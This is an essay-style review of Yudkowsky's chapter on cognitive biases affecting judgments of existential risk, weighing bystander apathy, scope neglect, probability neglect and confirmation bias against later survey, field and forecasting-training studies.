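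Yudkowsky gives the two usual explanations. Diffusion of responsibility means that everyone hopes someone else will deal with the problem, so nobody feels much pressure to act. Pluralistic ignorance means that people who aren't sure whether there is an emergency look to others while trying to look calm themselves. Everyone sees calm faces and concludes that nothing is wrong. Pluralistic ignorance can explain why people stayed in a smoky room. Selfishness can't explain this, since they seemed to be in danger too. A person sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time. People in groups may also be slower to notice the danger. According to an online textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, people working alone noticed the smoke in about 5 seconds, while in groups it took over 20 seconds for anyone to notice.

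Yudkowsky's other example is weaker than he makes it sound. He writes that a student who seemed to be having an epileptic seizure got help 85% of the time from a single bystander and 31% of the time from five. But *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), which reported the experiment, gives 31% as the share of individual subjects who helped when they wrongly believed that four others were listening. If five real people had each had an independent 31% chance of helping, the student would have got help about 84% of the time, almost the same as with one. The experiment is good evidence that individuals feel less responsible in a group, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky's statement that groups are also less likely to act collectively.

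Yudkowsky uses bystander apathy to explain why more people aren't doing something about an existential risk if it is real. After going through the chapter's other biases as possible reasons, he suggests that people may be failing to act because they are all asking this same question and looking around to see whether anyone else is alarmed. This correctly implies that inaction is poor evidence of safety when everyone is copying everyone else. But if some of the people who look calm have studied the danger, their calm is some evidence of safety. Bystanders in a laboratory also have only a few minutes to decide, while people worried about extinction have years to read and ask questions.

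Later field evidence is more encouraging about groups. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I be Helped?*, studied 219 surveillance videos of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm things down or help a victim. On average, nearly four of about 16 bystanders intervened, and each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would help by a factor of about 1.1. The researchers did not test whether each individual becomes less likely to act when others are present. Help can be more likely in a larger crowd even if each person is more reluctant, because there are more potential helpers.

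A street fight is a poor model for an extinction risk for two reasons. First, bystanders can see that a fight is happening, whereas a possible extinction risk is more like smoke of unknown origin, and previous research suggests that people are less apathetic when the danger is obvious. Second, one or two people can often stop a fight, but preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war takes many people, so one person acting may not be enough.

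### A different mode of thinking

Near the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky writes that 500 million deaths, and especially extinction, seem to "trigger a different mode of thinking", in which deaths stop mattering and predictions stop requiring expertise. He thinks this is specific to catastrophes much larger than the worst in written history, which killed tens of millions of people. His examples are people who say that humanity may not deserve to survive, and people who would be horrified by a plan to wipe out Britain, or by a child's cancer diagnosis, but discuss the end of humanity calmly.

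Yudkowsky connects this with the idea that people evaluate descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Extinction would include the death of everyone a person loves, but the phrase "end of the world" makes people think of myths and films. Scope neglect alone would make people feel about as bad about extinction as about a smaller disaster, but Yudkowsky thinks they feel less bad about extinction. His evidence for this was anecdotal, so he called for experiments.

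Surveys suggest that few people welcome extinction. In one study from Schubert, Caviola and Faber's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), 78% of 183 Americans called it bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues also let people answer "neither good nor bad" in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026). In their American and Chinese samples, 66% to 70% said bad, 6% to 9% said good, and about a quarter said neither. The people who said neither may be closest to the calm attitude that Yudkowsky noticed. Neither team asked the same people the same question about a smaller disaster, so these answers don't show whether people feel less about extinction.

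### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

Schubert and colleagues compared extinction with a smaller catastrophe, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those people which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or the one between 80% and everyone dying. The table shows the share who chose the second difference, which the researchers counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

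| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People whose top cause is existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| With a reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
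| Survivors' descendants have a very good, very long future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The researchers conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. This is almost the reverse of the calm that Yudkowsky describes, although a question that gives the percentage of people who die may itself make people think about victims.

The basic answer need not come from a bias. Going from no deaths to 80% adds four times as many deaths as going from 80% to 100%, so someone who cares only about the people killed should find the first step worse. Someone with scope neglect, who finds any huge catastrophe about equally awful, would give the same answer, so the researchers can't tell from this question which reason a person had. The jump to 77% doesn't show a bias either, because the researchers had now told people that the future would be wonderful. People who think extinction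 is worse the better the future it destroys ought to change their answer in response.

The effect of the reminder is better evidence of neglect. The reminder was only that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and have a long future, but not from extinction, which people could have worked out for themselves. Yet the share who found extinction uniquely bad doubled in Britain, so many people had probably not considered the point. Some may also have taken the request to remember the long-term consequences as a hint about the right answer. Even after the reminder, half the British sample did not find extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that for many of them this was a moral view rather than an oversight.

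### What would make extinction the top priority?

Coleman and colleagues asked people how likely extinction was, and how likely it would have to be for governments and society to make preventing it their highest priority. The median American estimate was 5% in the next 100 years, and the median Chinese estimate was 15% this century, though the two samples did not differ significantly. The median likelihood required to make it the highest priority was 30% in the American sample and 40% in the Chinese sample. In a separate American sample, people ranked preventing extinction below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but above transportation and car crashes.

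The researchers then tried to change people's priorities in two ways. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they first asked half how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This made the much larger stakes of extinction easier to see, and the median required likelihood for extinction was 9.5% in this half and 20% in the other. But when people chose between spending on extinction risks and on current problems such as healthcare, the two halves gave nearly the same answers, averaging 0.64 and 0.54 on a scale from −3 to +3.

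In the other experiment, some people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value, which means multiplying the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. They then gave extinction the same priority as people without the training did. They also thought it less likely, with a median estimate of 5% instead of 12%.

The required likelihoods are not necessarily irrational, because spending decisions depend on how many deaths the money would prevent as well as how many are expected. A 30% chance of extinction is equivalent to an expected 2.4 billion deaths, even without counting future generations, but people may doubt that a programme against extinction would work, as they seem to have doubted the plan to preserve every horse farm in Kentucky. In one of the American samples, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but Coleman and colleagues did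 not ask in detail how much difference people thought it would make. Some people may also feel more strongly obliged to help those who are suffering now.

The public's median estimate fell a long way when the Forecasting Research Institute changed its question, so the percentages may not mean much. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, and says it would have to reach 30% to be the top priority, may only mean that extinction is unlikely and would have to be fairly likely before it took priority.

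A difference in moral views can't explain one result. In the American sample of 185 people, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. Yet 71% of the same sample said that extinction would have to be more likely than they believed it was for reducing the risk to be the highest priority. At least a third of them must therefore have contradicted themselves, perhaps because it is easy to agree that saving humanity should come first when competing priorities such as hospitals and schools haven't been mentioned.

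## Which way do these biases push, and does knowing about them help?

Yudkowsky uses most of the chapter's biases to explain why people might ignore a real existential risk. In these explanations, the biases all make people less worried, but many of them could also make people more worried. The table includes effects he mentions and others that follow from the same experiments.

| Bias | How it could lower concern | How it could raise concern |
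|---|---|---|
| Availability | Nobody remembers an extinction | Films and news make one easy to picture |
| Hindsight bias | The past looks predictable, so surprises seem unlikely | – |
| Conjunction fallacy | A detailed reassurance sounds convincing | A detailed disaster story sounds likely |
| Underestimating the chance that at least one of several things happens | People overlook how separate dangers add up | – |
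| Confirmation bias | Optimists look for good news | Pessimists look for bad news |
| Anchoring | People start from a low number | People start from a high number |
| Affect heuristic | People who like a technology see less risk in it | People who dislike it see more |
| Scope neglect | Billions of deaths feel little worse than millions | – |
| Overconfidence | An expert calls a disaster impossible | An expert calls it certain |
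| Bystander apathy | Everyone copies everyone else's calm | – |

Even the films could bias people in either direction. Yudkowsky suggests that they may also reassure people, because in them "the world ends up being saved". His warning about overconfident experts also applies to those who predict disaster, because if "a million to one" against a disaster is too confident, so are the same odds that it will happen.

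Four of the ten effects only lower concern and none only raises it, which is some evidence that neglect is the bigger problem. But counting biases is a weak test, because one strong bias can outweigh several weak ones. Yudkowsky was also worried about neglect when he chose the effects, and his list leaves out a bias that others have used to explain excessive fear.

### The case that people worry too much

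That bias is probability neglect. The legal scholar Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when people feel strong emotions, they focus on how bad an outcome would be and think too little about how likely it is. Someone who pays $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $900 may just be cautious. If the same person would also pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of the same loss, they are failing to account for the chance being 100 times smaller. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2003) uses this bias to explain why people often worry more about terrorism than about statistically larger everyday risks.

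People can neglect a probability without overestimating it. Some people who refuse to fly after a plane crash admit that the risk is tiny. Probability neglect makes people overreact to unlikely dangers, while scope neglect, which is ignoring the number of deaths, makes them underreact to enormous ones. The two errors therefore push in opposite directions when the danger is an unlikely route to extinction.

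Sunstein says that neglecting probability can also lead people to treat a real risk as if it did not exist. He thinks that when nobody can assign a probability to a risk, people might do well to focus on the worst case, and some routes to extinction are plausibly risks of this kind. His explanation also depends on strong emotion, so it may not apply to people who discuss the end of humanity as calmly as Yudkowsky says they do.

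Fear can also spread from person to person. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe how people come to endorse an alarming belief partly because others seem to hold it and partly because they want to stay socially acceptable. Activists can start such a cascade deliberately, with good or bad results. The smoke-filled room works in much the same way, except that people there copy each other's calm, which is an equally poor guide to the danger.

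James Hughes discusses millennialism, the expectation that the present world will end and a perfect one will replace it, in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, the chapter before Yudkowsky's in Bostrom and Ćirković's book. He finds it in medieval peasant revolts, revolutionary Marxism and predictions of superhuman AI. He warns that millennialists can err in either direction, through undue optimism or undue pessimism. He also warns of fatalism and of the belief that a particular person, group or project has a unique role in bringing about the perfect world.

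Hughes's two main examples of apocalyptic fear are also ambiguous. The United States spent heavily on defences against bioterrorism in the 1990s and more after September 11, although public health advocates said the money would do far more good against new infectious diseases. Hughes says apocalyptic fear arguably distorted these priorities, but adds that people may have feared new plagues too little.

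The other example is the Y2K bug. Old software stored years as two digits, and some people expected power plants and air traffic control to fail at the start of 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and replacements, and the day passed quietly. Many analysts credit the repairs, but whether they were needed remains controversial. Yudkowsky quotes Taleb's explanation that such disputes are hard to settle because, when nothing happens, it is difficult to tell whether prevention worked or was unnecessary.

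Too much fear might even lead to too little action, as the psychologist Steven Pinker argues in a passage quoted in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looks grim and so "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love". The survey can't show that warnings caused this attitude, and people who hold it may still support prevention. But it is a reason not to assume that raising someone's estimate of a risk will make them do more about it.

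### The case that people worry too little

Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that societies neglect rare catastrophes because people cannot recall examples, they become numb to very large numbers of deaths, and the law does too little to deter anyone from taking such risks. The name contrasts with the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by taking more. In a public lecture of the same title for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he pointed out that societies can learn from experience to solve that older problem, but can't learn this way from an extinction.

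Earthquake insurance shows how availability can produce both excessive worry and neglect. Sunstein reports that the share of people with insurance rises sharply after an earthquake and then declines steadily as memories fade. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he suggests using availability as a remedy, because people are more likely to protect themselves when reminded of cases where things went wrong. There are no such cases for human extinction, so campaigners have to use smaller disasters or fiction, and either could mislead people about what an extinction would be like.

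According to Wiener, the public usually worries more than experts about familiar, vivid risks, but experts worry more about rare catastrophes. The surveys described earlier give mixed support for this claim. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked for percentages, the public's median estimate was close to the experts', but when it asked the public for odds instead, the median was hundreds of thousands of times lower. The percentages suggest that the public is about as worried as the experts, while the odds suggest that it is hardly worried at all.

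Nobody knows the true probability, so neither answer shows whether the public's estimates are too high or too low. In Coleman and colleagues' surveys, people gave low priority to preventing extinction. This fits Wiener's argument better, although differences in values could also explain it. Wiener thinks the best reason to act in advance is that nobody can learn from experience of these disasters, which is true whether or not the public is biased. He also warns that a precaution against one catastrophe can make another more likely, so fear alone is a poor guide to which precautions to take.

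### Why clever people can be harder to correct

Confirmation bias can strengthen whatever someone already believes, so it can push judgments of risk either way. In Peter Wason's 1960 experiment, people were told that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule, and they tried to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Someone who guessed "numbers increasing by two" would try 8-10-12, hear that it fitted, and confidently announce the guess as the rule. The actual rule was any three numbers in ascending order. Trying 1-2-9 would have exposed the mistake, because it fits the rule but not the guess. Only 21% of people found the rule, and Yudkowsky says that later versions of the experiment usually had success rates around 20%.

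Testing examples that fit a guess can show that the guess is too broad. If the rule had been "even numbers increasing by two", someone who guessed "numbers increasing by two" could have found the error by trying 3-5-7. The method fails when the guess is too narrow, because every example that fits the guess also fits the rule. A clean safety record has a similar weakness. A perfectly safe laboratory would go ten years without an accident, but a laboratory that has an accident once a century on average usually would too.

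Wason's subjects had no stake in what the rule was. Yudkowsky says confirmation bias is stronger and harder to change when people care about the answer, as in politics. In one form, called disconfirmation bias, people examine unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence. They accept a conclusion they like if the evidence allows it, but accept one they dislike only if the evidence compels it. Two people who disagree can therefore see the same evidence and end up disagreeing more.

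Taber and Lodge tested this in two experiments with students, using arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The results supported all six of their predictions:

1. People who feel strongly about an issue rate arguments for their own side more highly, even when experimenters encourage them to be objective.
2. They spend more time and effort attacking opposing arguments.
3. When they can choose their sources, they choose ones that agree with them.
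4. Reading a balanced set of arguments makes their views more extreme.
5. These effects are larger in people with stronger views.
6. They are also larger in people who know more about politics, because these people have more ammunition against opposing arguments.

The sixth result is why Yudkowsky calls awareness of human fallibility "dangerous knowledge". People who learn about biases gain a new objection to almost any argument, and they become harder to correct if they use it only on opponents. He gives the example of a reader who dismisses Taber and Lodge's results as confirmation bias because the researchers found what they expected. He says he has done harm by teaching that reader about the bias.

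Knowledge can also be a good reason to resist an argument. An astronomer should look harder for flaws in an argument that the Sun goes round the Earth than in one for the opposite. So the sixth result doesn't by itself show that well-informed people reason worse. The behavior in the fourth result is harder to justify, since balanced arguments give both sides little reason to become more certain. But gun control and affirmative action are questions about values as well as facts, and people might behave differently when they estimate the chance of an asteroid impact.

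People may also make up their minds earlier than they realise. Griffin and Tversky asked 24 colleagues who were choosing between two job offers how likely they were to take each one. On average, they gave their favoured offer a 66% chance, yet 23 of them took it. Yudkowsky concludes that once people can guess what their answer will be, they have probably already decided. The favoured job may still have been the better one, but the finding supports a rule he quotes from the psychologist Norman Maier, that a group should discuss a problem as thoroughly as possible before anyone suggests a solution.

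### Facts before psychology

Yudkowsky ends his discussion of biases with "a final caution" that anyone who thinks an opponent is biased should first show that the opponent has made important factual errors. If there are none, he argues, the psychology doesn't matter. Someone might call a novel about an asteroid strike immature or apocalyptic, but we can learn how often asteroids hit the Earth only from astronomy and the historical record. He adds that every true idea a person finds uncomfortable will seem to fit the pattern of some psychological error.

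Yudkowsky and Hughes treat *Radical Evolution*, by the journalist Joel Garreau, very differently. Hughes uses the book's "Heaven" and "Hell" scenarios for new technologies to illustrate millennial optimism and pessimism, and says that he is not trying to judge the evidence for either. Yudkowsky complains that Garreau seems to regard slow growth in machine intelligence as a more mature idea than very rapid growth, when the speed is a technical question. Hughes doesn't dismiss forecasts just because they resemble religious prophecies, which would break Yudkowsky's rule. He accepts that great pessimism can be realistic, and calls the fear during the Cuban missile crisis "entirely warranted".

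Yudkowsky follows his own rule less closely when he explains why more people aren't doing something about an existential risk. He suggests about ten possible biases without first showing that these people have any facts wrong. His question begins "If existential risk X is real", so he isn't using the biases to prove that the risk is real. But he leaves out an obvious alternative, that some people have examined the evidence and found it weak, or have decided that they can't do anything useful. A reader who is already worried could easily use the list to dismiss everyone who isn't, which is the misuse he warns against.

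### Higher stakes and better training

To support his claim that high stakes don't make people think better, Yudkowsky cites an experiment that offered people in China the equivalent of three months' salary. But the experiment measured preferences about risk, so it is weak evidence about whether high stakes reduce mistakes on questions with right answers.

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) provide a better test in *Cognitive Biases*. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong, including anchoring questions and a logic puzzle with cards. Each student first answered questions about one bias with no bonus, then questions about a different bias with a possible bonus of $1.30 (636 students) or $130 (600 students). The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income.

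The students with the larger bonus took about 40% longer to answer, but they did significantly better on only one of six types of task, which consisted of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and ball together cost 110 shillings, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10, but it costs 5. Even with the larger bonus, error rates ranged from 40% to 90%. The 68 researchers and graduate-level students who predicted the results had expected the larger bonus to improve performance by an average of 25% over the smaller one.

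This strongly supports the claim that people don't avoid these errors just by trying harder. It is weaker evidence about what a society would do with more time. The students had at most 100 minutes for the whole session, while people who study extinction can spend years on it, learn new methods and check each other's work.

Training has had better results than money. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers in four forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015 to receive training or not. They gave probabilities for political and economic events, such as Russia testing a missile by a certain date. The training took less than an hour and covered common biases, but also practical methods such as averaging several estimates and checking how often similar events had happened before.

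The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is:

score = 2(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to "yes", and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Trained forecasters scored 10–11% better than untrained ones in the first year, and 12%, 6% and 7% better in the next three. In the second year, the average score was 0.34 with training and 0.39 without. On yes-or-no questions, that is like always giving the correct answer a probability of 59% instead of 56%, which is a modest gain but a large one for an hour of training.

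Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) studied the first three years of the same project in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* and found that an hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year. Forecasters were overconfident by about 3% overall, and by 1% when they had both training and a team. This error is much smaller than the one Alpert and Raiffa found even after training, although the tasks differed and the tournament forecasters were volunteers who stayed for months and chose which questions to answer.

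It is unclear how much of this would carry over to extinction. In the fourth year of Chang and colleagues' experiment, trained forecasters recorded which methods they used, and the forecasts that relied on comparisons with similar past events were the most accurate. This may be partly because such comparisons are available for easier questions. There are no past human extinctions to compare with, and nobody can score a forecast of extinction and learn from the result.

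After reviewing earlier studies, Chang and colleagues conclude that simply telling people about biases is the cheapest way to reduce them but also the least effective. This fits the drawbridge experiment, where warning people about hindsight failed. They report better results from teaching people what to do instead. Yudkowsky offers some practical advice but mostly describes errors, so reading his chapter is unlikely to improve anyone's estimates much without further practice.

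### Who should be on the committee?

Yudkowsky thinks the member of his physics-disaster committee who knows about bias, ideally also a physicist, should remember three cases:

- **Fermi.** When Leo Szilard proposed that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb, Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!". Yudkowsky says Fermi thought the possibility too remote to be worth investigating.
- **Castle Bravo.** Physicists expected this nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had not considered a reaction in lithium-7. At least one person died in the larger area of fallout.
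- **Kelvin.** Lord Kelvin used several independent calculations to argue that the Earth could not be as much as 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old.

Fermi's mistake was a quick judgment, and knowing about overconfidence might have made him more cautious. The Castle Bravo physicists did their calculation correctly but left out a reaction. An expert on bias could have asked for a wider safety margin, but only someone who knew nuclear physics could have found the missing reaction. Kelvin's case is the most worrying for a committee, because several calculations can agree and still be wrong if they all depend on the same incomplete physics. All three cases support Yudkowsky's view that knowledge of bias is not enough without expertise in the subject.

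Yudkowsky's examples of experts wrongly dismissing ideas don't show how often experts make such mistakes, because he picked cases in which the experts were wrong. People remember when a famous physicist wrongly dismissed an idea, but not the many occasions when physicists rightly dismissed one. Elsewhere in the chapter, Yudkowsky describes a similar problem, in which a recruiter overrates his own judgment because he never sees how the candidates he rejected would have performed.

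The law professor Johnson (2016) suggests nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's committee in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*. He argues that government agencies are likely to misjudge the dangers of their own experiments, and that judges with no special scientific training may do better. One example is a particle collider that an American government laboratory started up in 2000. Critics thought it might create a form of matter that could destroy the Earth. One risk model gave an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 for the chance of this, which a report commissioned by the laboratory called "a comfortable margin of error". A second version of the report lowered the limit to 1 in 100,000. Johnson calculates that a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone is equivalent to more than 700,000 certain deaths.

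That number is an upper limit, and the real risk may have been far smaller. But people can ask whether such a limit is acceptable without understanding particle physics, and those who want to run an experiment may be the wrong ones to decide. A physicist who knows about biases could still want to run it. A judge would be more independent, but would not have noticed the missing reaction in lithium-7.
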